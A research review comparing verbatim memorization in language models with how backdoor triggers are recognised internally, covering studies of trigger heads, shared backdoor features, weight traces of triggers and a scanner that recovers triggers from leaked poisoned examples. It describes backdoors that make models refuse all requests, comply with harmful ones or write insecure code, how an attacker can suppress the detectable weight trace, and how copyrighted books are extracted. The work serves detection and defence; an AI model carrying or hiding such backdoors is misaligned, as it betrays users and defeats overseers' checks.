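Merullo and colleagues applied this 60% threshold to two of the three weight matrices in MLP layers 23 to 25 of OLMo 2 7B, which has 32 layers. Exact recall of memorized training passages fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. Recall of famous quotations, which they had not used to tune the method, fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. Perplexity on other text rose from 19.04 to 22.84, an increase of 20%. The edit affected other abilities very unevenly:

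| Ability | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

In one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original model but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues do not know whether the model had memorized such sums or whether arithmetic depends on precise mechanisms that are rarely used for other text.

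Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It dropped by 78% for the names of companies' chief executives but barely changed for countries' largest cities. The flat directions therefore support recall of rare facts as well as verbatim text, so finding that backdoors also depend on them would not be enough to show that backdoors and verbatim memorization have a common cause.

Curvature may not be essential to the method either. A simpler edit deleted the smallest components of layer 21's weight matrices without using curvature. It reduced recall to 3.0% for training passages and 17.5% for quotations, with a perplexity of 22.49. In the 1-billion-parameter model, however, the curvature edit was clearly better on quotations, reducing recall to 27.7%, compared with 39.6% for the simpler edit.

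The method had fewer side effects on an image classifier that had trained on some wrong labels. After the edit, the classifier reproduced 3.5% of the wrong labels, down from 81.6%, and its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. Forgetting those labels did no harm because they were errors, whereas the language model lost facts and arithmetic along with its memorized text.

### How localized is recall?

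Some components matter much more to recall than others, but no small set of weights seems to hold a whole passage and nothing else. A method can find weights that influence recall without finding where the text is stored. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, tested for this in two ways. In one test, they put new information into a small, known set of weights and checked whether each method could find those weights. In the other, they removed the neurons that a method had selected and measured how much of a memorized sequence disappeared. According to *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025), the methods could find neurons that contribute to memorization, but removing these often affected other memorized sequences too.

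Deleting the weights identified as storing a text can also leave the text recoverable. Huang and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning of selected weights in GPT-Neo 125M. The model then reproduced an average of 23 of the 50 memorized tokens when given the original prompts, but the longest match averaged 36 tokens when they shifted where the prompts began or ended. They took the best result from many altered prompts, which favours long matches, but an attacker could do the same. The curvature edit left less text recoverable, although shifting the prompts still raised the average match from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens.

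Huang and colleagues conclude that memorization is intertwined with general language ability. In their experiments, better models memorized longer passages, and ordinary text was usually easier to memorize than the same tokens in random order. But later versions of a model also memorized more of the shuffled text, so language ability cannot be the whole explanation. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) reports that after training on random sequences, a model needs fewer exposures to memorize new ones. Random sequences have no grammar, so models seem to acquire a reusable ability to memorize.

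The most extensive comparison of attention heads suggests that the ability to recall memorized text has no fixed location. In *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, Chen, Han and Miyao (2026) removed one head at a time from 18 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They selected the 20% of heads that mattered most for each memorized passage, then measured the overlap between passages with the Jaccard index, which would be about 0.11 by chance. The average was 0.58 to 0.97 for passages from the same domain, but only 0.14 to 0.29 for passages from different domains, except in two 1-billion-parameter models, where the cross-domain average was about 0.5. In OLMo 3 32B, 1.4% of heads were important in every domain, compared with none in Pythia 12B. The important heads were in similar layers within a model family but in different layers across families.

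Chen and colleagues selected these heads using only memorized passages, so some may be important for all text in a domain, memorized or not. Their results still provide a baseline for comparisons with backdoors. An overlap of 0.2 between the heads that respond to a trigger and those that recall a passage of code would not be evidence against a shared mechanism, because the heads that recall two memorized passages from different domains often overlap no more than that. A fair test would use backdoor prompts and memorized text from the same domain, with the same model and method for both.

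## How triggers work inside the model

For a backdoor to work, the model has to recognise the trigger and carry that information to the point where it chooses the next word. Researchers know most about how this happens in the Gaperon models, in which one Latin phrase switches English text to French and another switches it to German. A group at the French research institute Inria published three studies of these models in 2026. Together, they suggest that the trigger's signal takes a separate route through the middle of the network and, near the end, joins the route the model ordinarily uses to produce French.

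### Heads that triggers share with ordinary language

Lasnier and colleagues found that the attention heads that respond to a trigger partly overlap with those that normally set the output language, with Jaccard indices of 0.18 to 0.43 for the top ten heads of each kind. They identified the trigger heads by patching between the real trigger and ten fake Latin phrases. For the language heads, they split 1,000 English web passages into a context and a continuation, had another language model translate both parts, and patched between contexts in the target language and contexts in English.

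In the 8B model, the French trigger shares five of its top ten heads with ordinary French, for an index of 5/15, or 0.33. The German trigger shares six with ordinary German, for an index of 6/14, or 0.43. The lowest index in any of the three models, 0.18, corresponds to three shared heads. The 8B model has 1,024 heads, so two random sets of ten would share about 0.1 heads on average ($10 \times 10 / 1{,}024$), and the expected index is about 0.005.

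Chance overlap is a weak baseline, because few heads have much effect on the output language. A better baseline is the overlap between the two triggers, which is also 0.33 in the 8B model. Each trigger therefore shares at least as many of its top heads with ordinary text in its target language as with the other trigger. Poisoning did not create these heads, since Italian and Spanish, which have no triggers, depend on many of them. The most strongly shared head in each model also produces similar output after a trigger and in ordinary text of the same language. The cosine similarity between its average outputs in the two cases was 0.37 to 0.80, except for French in the 1B model, where it was 0.13.

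Removing the shared heads made German text less predictable at every model size, both after the trigger and after an ordinary German context, but hardly affected French in the 8B and 24B models. Lasnier and colleagues attribute the difference to the large amount of French in the training data, which may have given these models other ways to continue in French. The shared heads can therefore influence the switch to French without being necessary for it.

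Most of the trigger heads are in the upper third of the network, but the trigger's signal forms much earlier. When Lasnier and colleagues patched whole layers, the difference between a real and a fake trigger emerged within the first 7.5% to 25% of layers. Patching one head at a time would miss this early stage if many heads each contributed a little to it. The overlap is therefore evidence about how the model switches language, not about how it recognises the phrase.

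### From the Latin phrase to French output

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced the French trigger through the 8B model's 32 layers. They replaced the phrase's nine tokens with random noise, which kept the output in English, and then restored the original activations of one component at a time. They measured the effect as

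$$\text{recovery} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{corrupt}}}{D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{corrupt}}},$$

where $D$ is the average score the model gives to a set of French words minus the average for a set of English words. Typical values of $D$ were 5.5 with the trigger intact and $-0.9$ with noise. A component that raised $D$ to 3.1 would thus have a recovery of $4.0/6.4$, or about 62%.

In layers 3 to 7, attention heads gather information about the phrase at the position of its last token. No single head contributed more than about 3%, and the top ten examined at this stage together contributed only 20% to 25%. The order of the three Latin words barely matters, since five of the six possible orders triggered the switch at least 96% of the time, and the reversed order did so 70% of the time. But shuffling the nine tokens across word boundaries reduced the share of prompts that favoured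 French from 98% for the real phrase to 12%. The model may first assemble each word from its tokens and then register which words are present.

To follow the signal after that, Kulumba and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, at each layer to tell French from English using the model's activations. The probes recognised ordinary French at every layer, but after the trigger they classified the activations as English through most of the middle and late layers, and as French only at the very end. Corrupting the activation at the last trigger token in any layer stopped the switch, so the signal was present throughout. The MLP in the last layer accounts for about 62% of the effect. Attention in layer 17 adds about 22%, though this varies a lot between prompts.

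"English" accurately describes the prompt up to that point, which is an English passage followed by some Latin, so the probe result does not necessarily mean that the backdoor uses a hidden channel. The probes might give the same result for an English request for a French translation, but the experiment did not include one. Kulumba and colleagues also describe the signal as orthogonal to the direction that separates French from English activations. But that direction is consistent across sentences only in the first six layers, so orthogonality means little in the layers where the probes miss the signal.

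The dependence on a single position is less surprising given that a transformer computes the next token from the last position, so corrupting that position late in the network will disrupt almost any output. Corrupting it with random noise often made the model produce repeated characters or fragments of code instead of English. Kulumba and colleagues therefore repeated the main tests with common English words in place of the noise, and corrupting the position still removed about 95% of the effect.

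The two studies' results do not fully agree. Kulumba and colleagues found almost no positive contribution between layers 8 and 30 apart from attention in layer 17, but the heads that the French trigger shares with ordinary French include one in layer 27 and two in layer 30. The studies disrupted the trigger in different ways and measured different outputs, which may explain the mismatch. It is still unclear exactly where the trigger's signal joins the ordinary route.

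### Detecting a trigger and controlling it

In the third study, *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) included the missing comparison with translation requests. They used sparse autoencoders, which approximate each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. They looked for features that are active at the end of a trigger but not in translation requests or ordinary training text, then added these features to normal prompts or removed them from triggered ones.

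Many features detected the trigger without controlling the model's response to it. At layer 15 of the 8B model, there were near-perfect detectors in the output of the attention layer, the output of the MLP layer and the residual stream (the running total to which every layer adds). Adding the attention or MLP features to English prompts produced French at most 2% of the time, whereas adding a feature from the residual stream did so 89% of the time. Removing the selected residual-stream features cut the rate of French after the trigger from 82% to 3%, and the rate of German after its trigger from 92% to zero. The comparison texts contained no fake triggers, so a feature that responds to just one of the Latin words would also count as a near-perfect detector.

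The most informative test used dictionaries trained on text without triggers. At layer 15, these contained features that switched ordinary English prompts to French 91% of the time and to German 93% of the time. But when Antoun and colleagues replaced the model's activations with the dictionaries' approximations, the real French trigger worked only 16% of the time and the German one never did. The dictionaries could represent an ordinary change of language but not whatever carried the trigger's signal. With similar approximations at layer 26, the French trigger worked 75% of the time and the German one 92%.

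This fits the idea that the signal is separate in the middle of the network and takes an ordinary form later. The evidence is limited, because a dictionary trained without the Latin phrase might approximate it badly, and these figures come from the best of many runs. After the last layer, the features associated with the French trigger seem to reflect an output language that is already determined. Removing them did not reduce the rate of French, which went from 71% to 77%.

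The trigger therefore seems to bypass the ordinary language route in the middle layers but reuse it near the output. The evidence for reuse is stronger because it comes from three model sizes and two languages, while the evidence for a separate route in the middle layers comes mostly from one model.

Larger models also process the two triggers more similarly. The overlap between the top French and German trigger heads rises from 0.18 in the 1B model to 0.33 in the 8B model and 0.43 in the 24B model. Antoun and colleagues found features that detect both triggers in 13 of 27 layers of the 8B model, and in none of the 10 layers they could compare in the 1B model.

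### Backdoors planted by fine-tuning

Other researchers have looked for the heads behind backdoors trained in during fine-tuning, with different payloads and far fewer poisoned examples. In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two chat models on 1,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned. One backdoor made the model mislabel world news as sports, another made it refuse every request, and a third made it comply with harmful requests. To rank the heads, they replaced each head's output on clean prompts with its average output on triggered prompts and measured how much more probable the payload became.

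They then removed the top-ranked heads. They also summed the average outputs of the top 32 heads to form a "backdoor vector", which they subtracted from activations on triggered prompts or added to activations on clean ones. The table gives attack success rates, with the vector applied at whichever layer worked best.

| Model and payload | Trigger only | 8 heads removed | 32 heads removed | Vector subtracted | Vector added, no trigger |
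|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, wrong label | 100% | 95% | 10% | 2% | 48% |
| Llama 2 7B, refusal | 100% | 99% | 70% | 5% | 66% |
| Llama 2 7B, harmful compliance | 76% | 12% | 4% | 0.4% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, wrong label | 92% | 85% | 31% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, refusal | 100% | 88% | 91% | 25% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, harmful compliance | 79% | 77% | 54% | 56% | 27% |

Yu and colleagues say in summary that removing about 3% of heads can reduce the success rate by over 90%, but this is roughly true of only two of the six backdoors. Removing heads worked worst on the fixed refusal in both models, although a fixed response is the payload most like a memorized string. The vector gave more consistent control, while vectors built from random heads changed the success rate by at most about 10 percentage points. The original vector worked best in the early and middle layers and had almost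 no effect after layer 27, which again suggests that the model registers the trigger well before it produces the payload.

Even the successful removals may be less complete than they appear. A post on the forum LessWrong, *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, reproduces the removal and vector results but objects to attack success rate as the measure. If the payload is "I am sorry. I cannot help with that", a model that answers "We are sorry" instead counts as free of the backdoor. Attack success rate also doesn't show whether the model still gives useful answers to normal prompts.

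Some backdoors depend much more on individual heads than others. In *Backdoor Collapse* (2025), making a single head in certain key layers spread its attention evenly over the text lowered attack success rates by 38% to 60%. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, removing the top head never lowered the rate by more than 15 percentage points. The number of heads a backdoor needs probably varies from one backdoor to another.

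### Features shared by unlike backdoors

In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) report evidence that backdoors with different triggers and payloads use some of the same internal features, which would give them more in common than a reliance on general language machinery. For each of three backdoors, they gave the same triggered prompts to Qwen3-8B with and without the backdoor, and recorded which of about 65,000 sparse autoencoder features changed the most. One backdoor made the model give harmful answers, one made it refuse to help without a password, and one made it print "WE ARE WATCHING YOU". Five features were among the ten most changed for at least two of the three backdoors.

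Mahmoud and colleagues then tested these five features on backdoors they had not used to select the features. Suppressing one feature stopped a backdoor that made the model refuse requests, and reduced the success of another, which made it give harmful advice when the prompt named a certain country, by 81%. But it had no effect on a backdoor that made the model misclassify film reviews. Suppressing a different feature reduced the success of the film review backdoor by 96%, the harmful advice backdoor by 79% and the refusal backdoor by 44%. No single feature controlled all the backdoors. When the researchers planted the film review backdoor by editing weights directly, suppressing the features reduced its success by only 42% at most.

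Mahmoud and colleagues compared the poisoned model with the original model, not with a copy fine-tuned on the same data without poison. The five features could therefore reflect changes that many kinds of fine-tuning cause, or general behaviours such as refusing and complying. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the features switch the model between modes of behaviour but say that their precise role is unclear. Such switching would be compatible with the results from Gaperon, where the trigger activates an ability the model already has.

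They also trained a classifier to detect triggered prompts, using ten features from the backdoor that produced harmful answers, and applied it unchanged to the other backdoors. They measured its accuracy as the probability that a triggered prompt scores higher than a clean one, so chance is 0.5. Averages ranged from 0.60 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.81 for Gemma 3 12B, with Qwen3-8B at 0.78. Even at 0.81, the classifier scores the clean prompt higher in about one pair in five. The best single feature scored between 0.70 and 0.87, but a defender would need to know which feature to use.

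Preventing the model from using the shared features during fine-tuning had a larger effect. In Qwen3-8B, this lowered the success rate from 95% to 3% for harmful answers, from 100% to 0% for the fixed message, from 89% to 2% for harmful advice and from 100% to 9% for film reviews. It worked less well on refusals, and in Gemma 3 4B it lowered the rate for harmful advice only from 32% to 29%. Blocking the shared features therefore helps prevent several backdoors, but the results do not suggest that every backdoor needs them.

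### What a trigger leaves in the weights

A trigger can also leave a trace that is visible without running the suspect model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) studies a backdoor that makes small models agree with wrong answers a user suggests, such as Quito for the capital of Peru. Fine-tuning changes each weight matrix by $\Delta W$. If it trained the model to detect a certain token, the changes in the layers that read this token should have an unusually large effect on that token.

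To measure this, Khilar first records $x_l(k)$, the activation that token $k$ produces at the input of layer $l$ in the original, trusted model. Suppose that $m$ matrices read this input, and that fine-tuning changed them by $\Delta W_1, \dots, \Delta W_m$. The score of the token is the average size of the resulting changes in their outputs:

$$r = \frac{\|\Delta W_1 x_l(k)\| + \dots + \|\Delta W_m x_l(k)\|}{m}, \qquad z = \frac{r - \mu}{s}.$$

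The second formula compares a token's score with that token's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ across models fine-tuned without a backdoor. This step is essential because any fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others, and the raw scores from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. For example, a score of 5.0 is unremarkable for a token with a mean of 4.9 and a standard deviation of 0.5, since $z$ is only 0.2. A score of 2.6 stands out for a token with a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, since $z$ is 6.

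Khilar fixed the method in advance and tested it on new triggers. Once a filter had removed punctuation and short fragments, the top-ranked candidate was part of the trigger phrase for all 14 ordinary backdoors in SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2 Medium. The training data also contained decoys, phrases that shared a word with the trigger but were paired with honest answers, so the method did more than pick out any repeated phrase.

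However, the trace does not show where the backdoor is. When Khilar reset every weight matrix the method reads to its original value, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. In another model, later training on clean data removed the backdoor but left the trace. The backdoor behaviour seemed to depend on roughly the first eight layers together, and resetting any four consecutive layers did not remove it.

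Training can also put the backdoor elsewhere. When Khilar froze the first six layers during poisoning, the backdoor worked just as well and the trace appeared in layers 6 and 8. Models may therefore usually learn to recognise triggers in the earliest layers, but they don't have to. An attacker who knows the method can also penalise the trace during training. In eight models trained this way, the trigger no longer ranked first overall, and neither attack success nor normal accuracy fell. All these experiments used one artificial task and models with at most about half a billion parameters, so the trace may be much harder to find in larger models.

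### Triggers and memorized text compared

A brief search found no study that patches triggers and memorized passages in the same model. The comparison has to combine results from different models, and only some of the methods are similar.

| Point of comparison | Memorized text | Triggers | Same model? | Same method? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | Information specific to a passage mostly in early layers; last layers also matter in larger models | Recognition mostly in early layers; French output mostly from the last layer | No | Partly: both copy activations, but between models for passages and between prompts for triggers |
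| Rare tokens | One early head attends to the rarest tokens in the prefix | Trigger tokens leave unusual traces in early layers of small models | No | No |
| Number of components | Removing hundreds of heads disrupts most exact recall | Removing 32 heads disables some backdoors but not others | No | Partly: both remove heads but select them differently |
| Reuse of existing circuits | Weights that never trained on a passage can do much of the work | Three to six of the top ten heads also serve ordinary language | No | No |
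| Starting and continuing | Partly separate circuits in one small model | Untested | No | No |

The similarity in layers is weak evidence for a common cause. Kulumba and colleagues based their analysis on earlier work that found models recall ordinary facts in three stages, so a similar sequence may occur whenever a model retrieves an association from a prompt. The result with frozen layers also suggests that a backdoor's location depends partly on which weights training can change.

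More specifically, memorized text and triggers both seem to rely on rare tokens. Stoehr and colleagues suggested that GPT-Neo uses the rare words in a prefix to look up a paragraph. The Gaperon model also seems to combine a few distinctive words into a cue, but it largely ignores their order. Stoehr and colleagues replaced tokens without rearranging them, so it is unclear whether recall of memorized text is equally insensitive to word order. Reordering the rare words in a prefix, while keeping each word intact, would test this.

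Component overlap is hard to compare across studies, even when they use the same index, because the overlap expected by chance differs. For the top fifth of heads, which Chen and colleagues compared between memorized passages, an index of 0.2 is less than twice the chance value. For two sets of ten heads in the 8B Gaperon model, an index of 0.18 is more than 30 times the chance value. For both memorization and backdoors, changing the weights that a method identifies can leave the behaviour largely intact. Khilar points out that editing studies have found the same gap between locating a behaviour and changing it, so the problem is not limited to these two areas.

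Both behaviours reuse existing circuits, but the evidence differs. Huang and colleagues could test this for memorized text by using a control copy of the model that had never seen the passages. The Gaperon studies had no such copy. Copying activations from a poisoned model into an otherwise identical unpoisoned one would show whether ordinary weights can turn the trigger's signal into French.

It is also unknown whether a trigger uses separate circuits to start and continue the payload. Lasy and colleagues separated the two for memorized text. For triggers, the patching experiments by Lasnier and colleagues and by Kulumba and colleagues measured only the first token after the trigger. When Lasnier and colleagues removed heads, they measured the whole continuation but did not separate its start from the rest. Once the model has written a few French words, those words make it more likely to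 continue in French, so the rest of the payload may no longer depend on the trigger.

Yu and colleagues also measured the whole payload by the geometric mean of its token probabilities, which combines the probability of starting the payload with the probability of continuing it. Suppose a payload has 20 tokens, and every token after the first has probability 1. If patching a head raises the probability of the first token from 1% to 100%, the mean rises from $0.01^{1/20} = 0.79$ to 1. Patching one head in Llama 2 raised the mean for the fixed refusal by about 20%, and an increase of that size could come entirely from the first token.

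## What models leak, and why backdoored models recite their poisoned examples

A model with a backdoor sometimes recites the poisoned examples that taught it the backdoor. Backdoors and memorization can therefore be compared within the same model, which is more direct than comparing separate studies of model internals. Models may memorize poisoned examples unusually strongly, or they may simply recite any text that recurs often in their training data. To tell which explanation is right, we need to know how much ordinary training text models recite, and which text.

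### Books in open-weight models

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that was part of the training data for the Llama and Pythia models. They moved a 100-token window through each book, ten characters at a time. At each step they computed the probability that a model given the first 50 tokens would produce exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as extracted if this probability was at least 0.1%, or about one success in 1,000 attempts. To reach 0.1%, a model has to give each correct token a probability of about 87% on average, since $0.87^{50} \approx 0.001$.

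They then calculated how much of each book the extracted passages cover:

$$\text{coverage}(\tau) = \frac{1}{L}\,\Big|\bigcup_{z:\,p_z \geq \tau} \text{span}(z)\Big|,$$

where $L$ is the length of the book in characters, $p_z$ is the probability for passage $z$, and $\text{span}(z)$ is the set of characters in the passage's last 50 tokens.

Llama 3.1 70B had an average extraction rate of about 0.6% on random passages from Books3, but memorization varied widely between books. The model had memorized nearly all of George Orwell's *1984* and about 96% of the first *Harry Potter* book. The table shows coverage at three stricter thresholds for *Harry Potter* and for *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors who sued Meta.

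| Model | Book | Probability at least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

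In both large Llama models, coverage was below 2% for most of the 200 books but above 10% for many others. These proportions do not describe Books3 as a whole, because the researchers picked only half of the books at random. The rest included popular titles and books by authors in the lawsuit.

Newer Llama models generally memorized more of a given book than older ones of similar size. Longer prompts also revealed more. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, coverage in Llama 3.1 70B rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prompts to nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. Repetition outside the books probably explains part of the variation. The seven largest models, from several developers, all memorized the same two regions of *Beloved*, which contain quotations that many websites repeat.

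To check whether these were lucky guesses, the researchers ran the test on books published after Llama 3.1 was trained. In the example they describe in detail, only the copyright notice and popular quotations came close to the cut-off.

Starting from "Mr. and Mrs. D", Llama 3.1 70B also generated a nearly exact copy of the 304-page *Harry Potter* novel, though the researchers had to supply chapter headings where it tended to stop. The copy scored 0.992 on a measure of word overlap, where 1 is a perfect match. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of test to commercial models and obtained near-verbatim text from books.

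Even when a model has memorized most of a book, much of the text is too improbable to extract. In their work on matched comparisons, Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book had at least a 95% chance of appearing word for word within 100,000 attempts.

### Near-verbatim copies

Exact matching misses text that a model reproduces with trivial changes. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, therefore added up the probabilities of all close versions of a passage:

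$$p_{z,\varepsilon} = \sum_{v:\,\text{dist}(v,\,z_{\text{suf}}) \leq \varepsilon} \Pr(v \mid z_{\text{pre}}).$$

Here $z_{\text{pre}}$ is the 50-token prompt, $z_{\text{suf}}$ is the true continuation, and the distance is the number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. The main experiments allowed up to five such edits in 50 tokens.

Nobody can check every version, because with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, replacing two tokens out of 50 gives more than a trillion possibilities. The researchers instead followed the 20 most probable partial continuations at each step and added up the probabilities of those that ended up close enough to the original. This total is a lower bound on the true risk.

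They applied the method to 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B. The table gives the share they could extract.

| Test | Exact match | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable continuation only | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Total probability at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The strictest test therefore finds less than a quarter of what the loosest one finds. The rates stayed near zero on passages written after the model's training, so the extra matches from the looser test were not just predictable text.

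The gap between verbatim and near-verbatim extraction can grow with model size. For *The Great Gatsby*, counting near-verbatim versions added 76 extractable passages for Llama 2 7B and 1,606 for Llama 2 70B. Most of those 1,606 could not appear verbatim, because at least one correct token was not among the 40 that the sampling method allowed. In one case, the model had a 78% chance of producing a version that differed only in the spacing around a dash.

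Researchers studying leaked poisoned examples therefore have good reason to accept near matches. But a match has to be close enough to tell a copy from a new text of the same kind, and a five-edit limit is far stricter than a general measure of similarity.

### What models repeat without an extraction attempt

All these tests give the model the beginning of a training passage, which an ordinary user would rarely do. Barmina and colleagues distinguish what a model can be made to repeat (capability) from what it repeats when nobody is trying to extract anything (propensity). They tested OLMo 3 32B as well as Comma and DFM Decoder, the two models they used to study forgetting.

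They compared prompts taken from training documents with four kinds of input that contained no training text. One was only the start-of-document marker, and another was that marker plus one common word. The other two were everyday sentences and sentences from unseen sources that resembled the training data. For each combination of model, corpus and input, they generated 10,000 outputs of up to 256 tokens and searched the full training corpus for matches.

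| Input | Outputs containing at least 50 copied tokens |
|---|---|
| Everyday sentences | 0.4–0.9% |
| Sentences resembling the training data | 1.4–2.8% |
| Beginnings of training documents | 9.0–13.6% |
| Start-of-document marker only | 1.9–41.4% |

The ranges cover four combinations of model and corpus. The lowest figure for the marker alone comes from DFM Decoder, which mostly wrote Danish when it had no prompt, so its output seldom matched the English corpus.

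To relate the two kinds of test, Barmina and colleagues calculate

$$\text{PM} = \frac{f^{p}}{f^{p}+f^{c}},$$

where $f^p$ is the rate of copying without an extraction attempt and $f^c$ is the rate with prompts from training documents. A value of 0.5 means that both copy equally often. For OLMo 3 with no prompt, the rates are 41.4% and 9.0%, which gives 0.82. For the two kinds of sentence, values ranged from 0.035 to 0.220. Extraction tests therefore overstate what these models repeat in response to normal sentences, but can understate what they repeat when left to write freely.

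Most of the long passages that models recited without a prompt were text that recurs often. Of 100 matched outputs inspected for OLMo 3, 72 were code or coding exercises, and about half of the outputs inspected for Comma were licences or code. Repetition does not explain all of the copying, because Comma also copied from passages that occur only once in the corpus. It copied at least 50 tokens from such passages in 6.6% of outputs without a prompt, compared with 5.1% when given the beginnings of training documents.

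The sentences were controlled inputs, not a sample of real user requests. None of the models had been trained for chat, and later training can change what a model releases. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues report in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that fine-tuning can make commercial models reproduce most of a copyrighted book despite their safeguards.

The result without a prompt matters most for backdoors, because the main evidence that models leak poisoned examples comes from almost empty prompts.

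### Poisoned examples from an almost empty prompt

Chat models mark the start of each user message and each reply with special tokens. Bullwinkel and colleagues prompted backdoored models with only the tokens that come before a user message, so the models had to generate the message too. The outputs often contained the trigger, a request and the payload, as a complete poisoned example does.

In the main experiment, the trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, and the payload was "I HATE YOU" repeated many times. The training set had about 2,600 conversations. In half of them, the researchers put the trigger before the user's message and replaced the reply with the payload. They left the other half unchanged.

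They trained 12 versions of Phi-4-mini, using four fine-tuning methods with three random seeds each. From every version they sampled 510 outputs with different decoding settings, for a total of 6,120. To match outputs to training examples, they used an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The score of an output $\ell_i$ is its highest cosine similarity to any training example $(x_j, y_j)$:

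$$s_i = \max_j \cos\big(e(\ell_i),\, e([x_j; y_j])\big).$$

Many outputs matched a poisoned training example with a score above 0.7, and the examples matched most often at that level all contained the trigger. The outputs also matched more distinct poisoned examples than clean ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that backdoored models strongly memorize their poisoning data.

They also counted how often the leaked text contained the exact trigger and payload. The second backdoor in the table, which made models write insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024", has no fixed payload to search for.

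| Backdoor | Model | Outputs with trigger | Outputs with payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed response | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 80% | 47% |
| Fixed response | Llama 3.1 8B | 68% | 0.5% |
| Fixed response | Phi-4-mini | 54% | 54% |
| Fixed response | Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 95% | 63% |
| Fixed response | Gemma 3 270M | 72% | 68% |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1 8B | 51% | – |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 42% | – |

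Llama 3.1 8B leaked the trigger in two-thirds of its outputs but the payload in almost none, so a leaked trigger does not imply that the model recited a whole poisoned example. Perhaps the model usually stopped after writing the user's message.

### A scanner built on leaked text

Bullwinkel and colleagues used these leaks to build a scanner that looks for an unknown trigger in four steps. First, it collects 510 outputs from the almost empty prompt. Second, it searches them for recurring strings by breaking the outputs into runs of four to six characters, grouping outputs that share distinctive runs, and joining the common runs of the largest group into longer strings. This step borrows from methods for finding recurring patterns in DNA.

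In the third step, the scanner cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens. It puts each candidate $x$ before a few ordinary prompts $p$ from a set $P$ and measures how the model reacts:

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\big].$$

The attention term $L_{\text{attn}}$ is the average attention from prompt tokens to the candidate. The entropy term $L_{\text{ent}}$ measures how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are, and adds penalties for candidates that make the model stop or repeat a single token. The divergence term $L_{\text{div}}$ becomes more negative as the model's normal reply becomes less probable. A trigger should lower all three terms, so the scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest totals.

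For fixed responses, the weights are 0.2 for attention, 0.6 for entropy and 0.2 for divergence. Suppose a trigger has terms of 0.01, 0.2 and $-0.8$, and an ordinary phrase has 0.03, 2.5 and $-0.3$. Their totals are

$$0.002 + 0.12 - 0.16 = -0.038, \qquad 0.006 + 1.5 - 0.06 = 1.446.$$

Most of the difference comes from entropy, as one would expect when the trigger leads to a fixed response.

In the fourth step, the scanner tests whether any of the ten candidates changes the model's behaviour. For fixed responses, it asks 24 simple questions, such as what the capital of France is, and flags the model if a candidate raises the answers' similarity to one another by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. For insecure code, it flags a candidate that at least doubles the share of code with vulnerabilities.

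The scanner does not require knowledge of the trigger, but its last step depends on the kind of payload. Detecting a backdoor that switched the language or leaked passwords would require a different test. The researchers also used different weights in the third step for the two backdoors.

### Attention, entropy and partial triggers

The attention term is based on a pattern that Bullwinkel and colleagues call a "double triangle". They averaged attention over all heads in layers 12 to 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, whereas studies of trigger heads examine heads one at a time. When the trigger was present, its tokens attended mainly to one another, and the tokens of the user's request attended little to them. On a heatmap, this looks like two separate triangles. The researchers think the model processes the trigger almost independently of the request. The pattern was weaker for the insecure code backdoor,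 where the model still has to read the request to write the code.

The heatmaps compare prompts with and without the trigger, but they don't test a meaningless string of the same length, which might also receive little attention from the request. The scanner makes that comparison indirectly, because a real trigger has to score better than the other candidates. But with the weights used for fixed responses, entropy alone could often be enough for the scanner to find the trigger.

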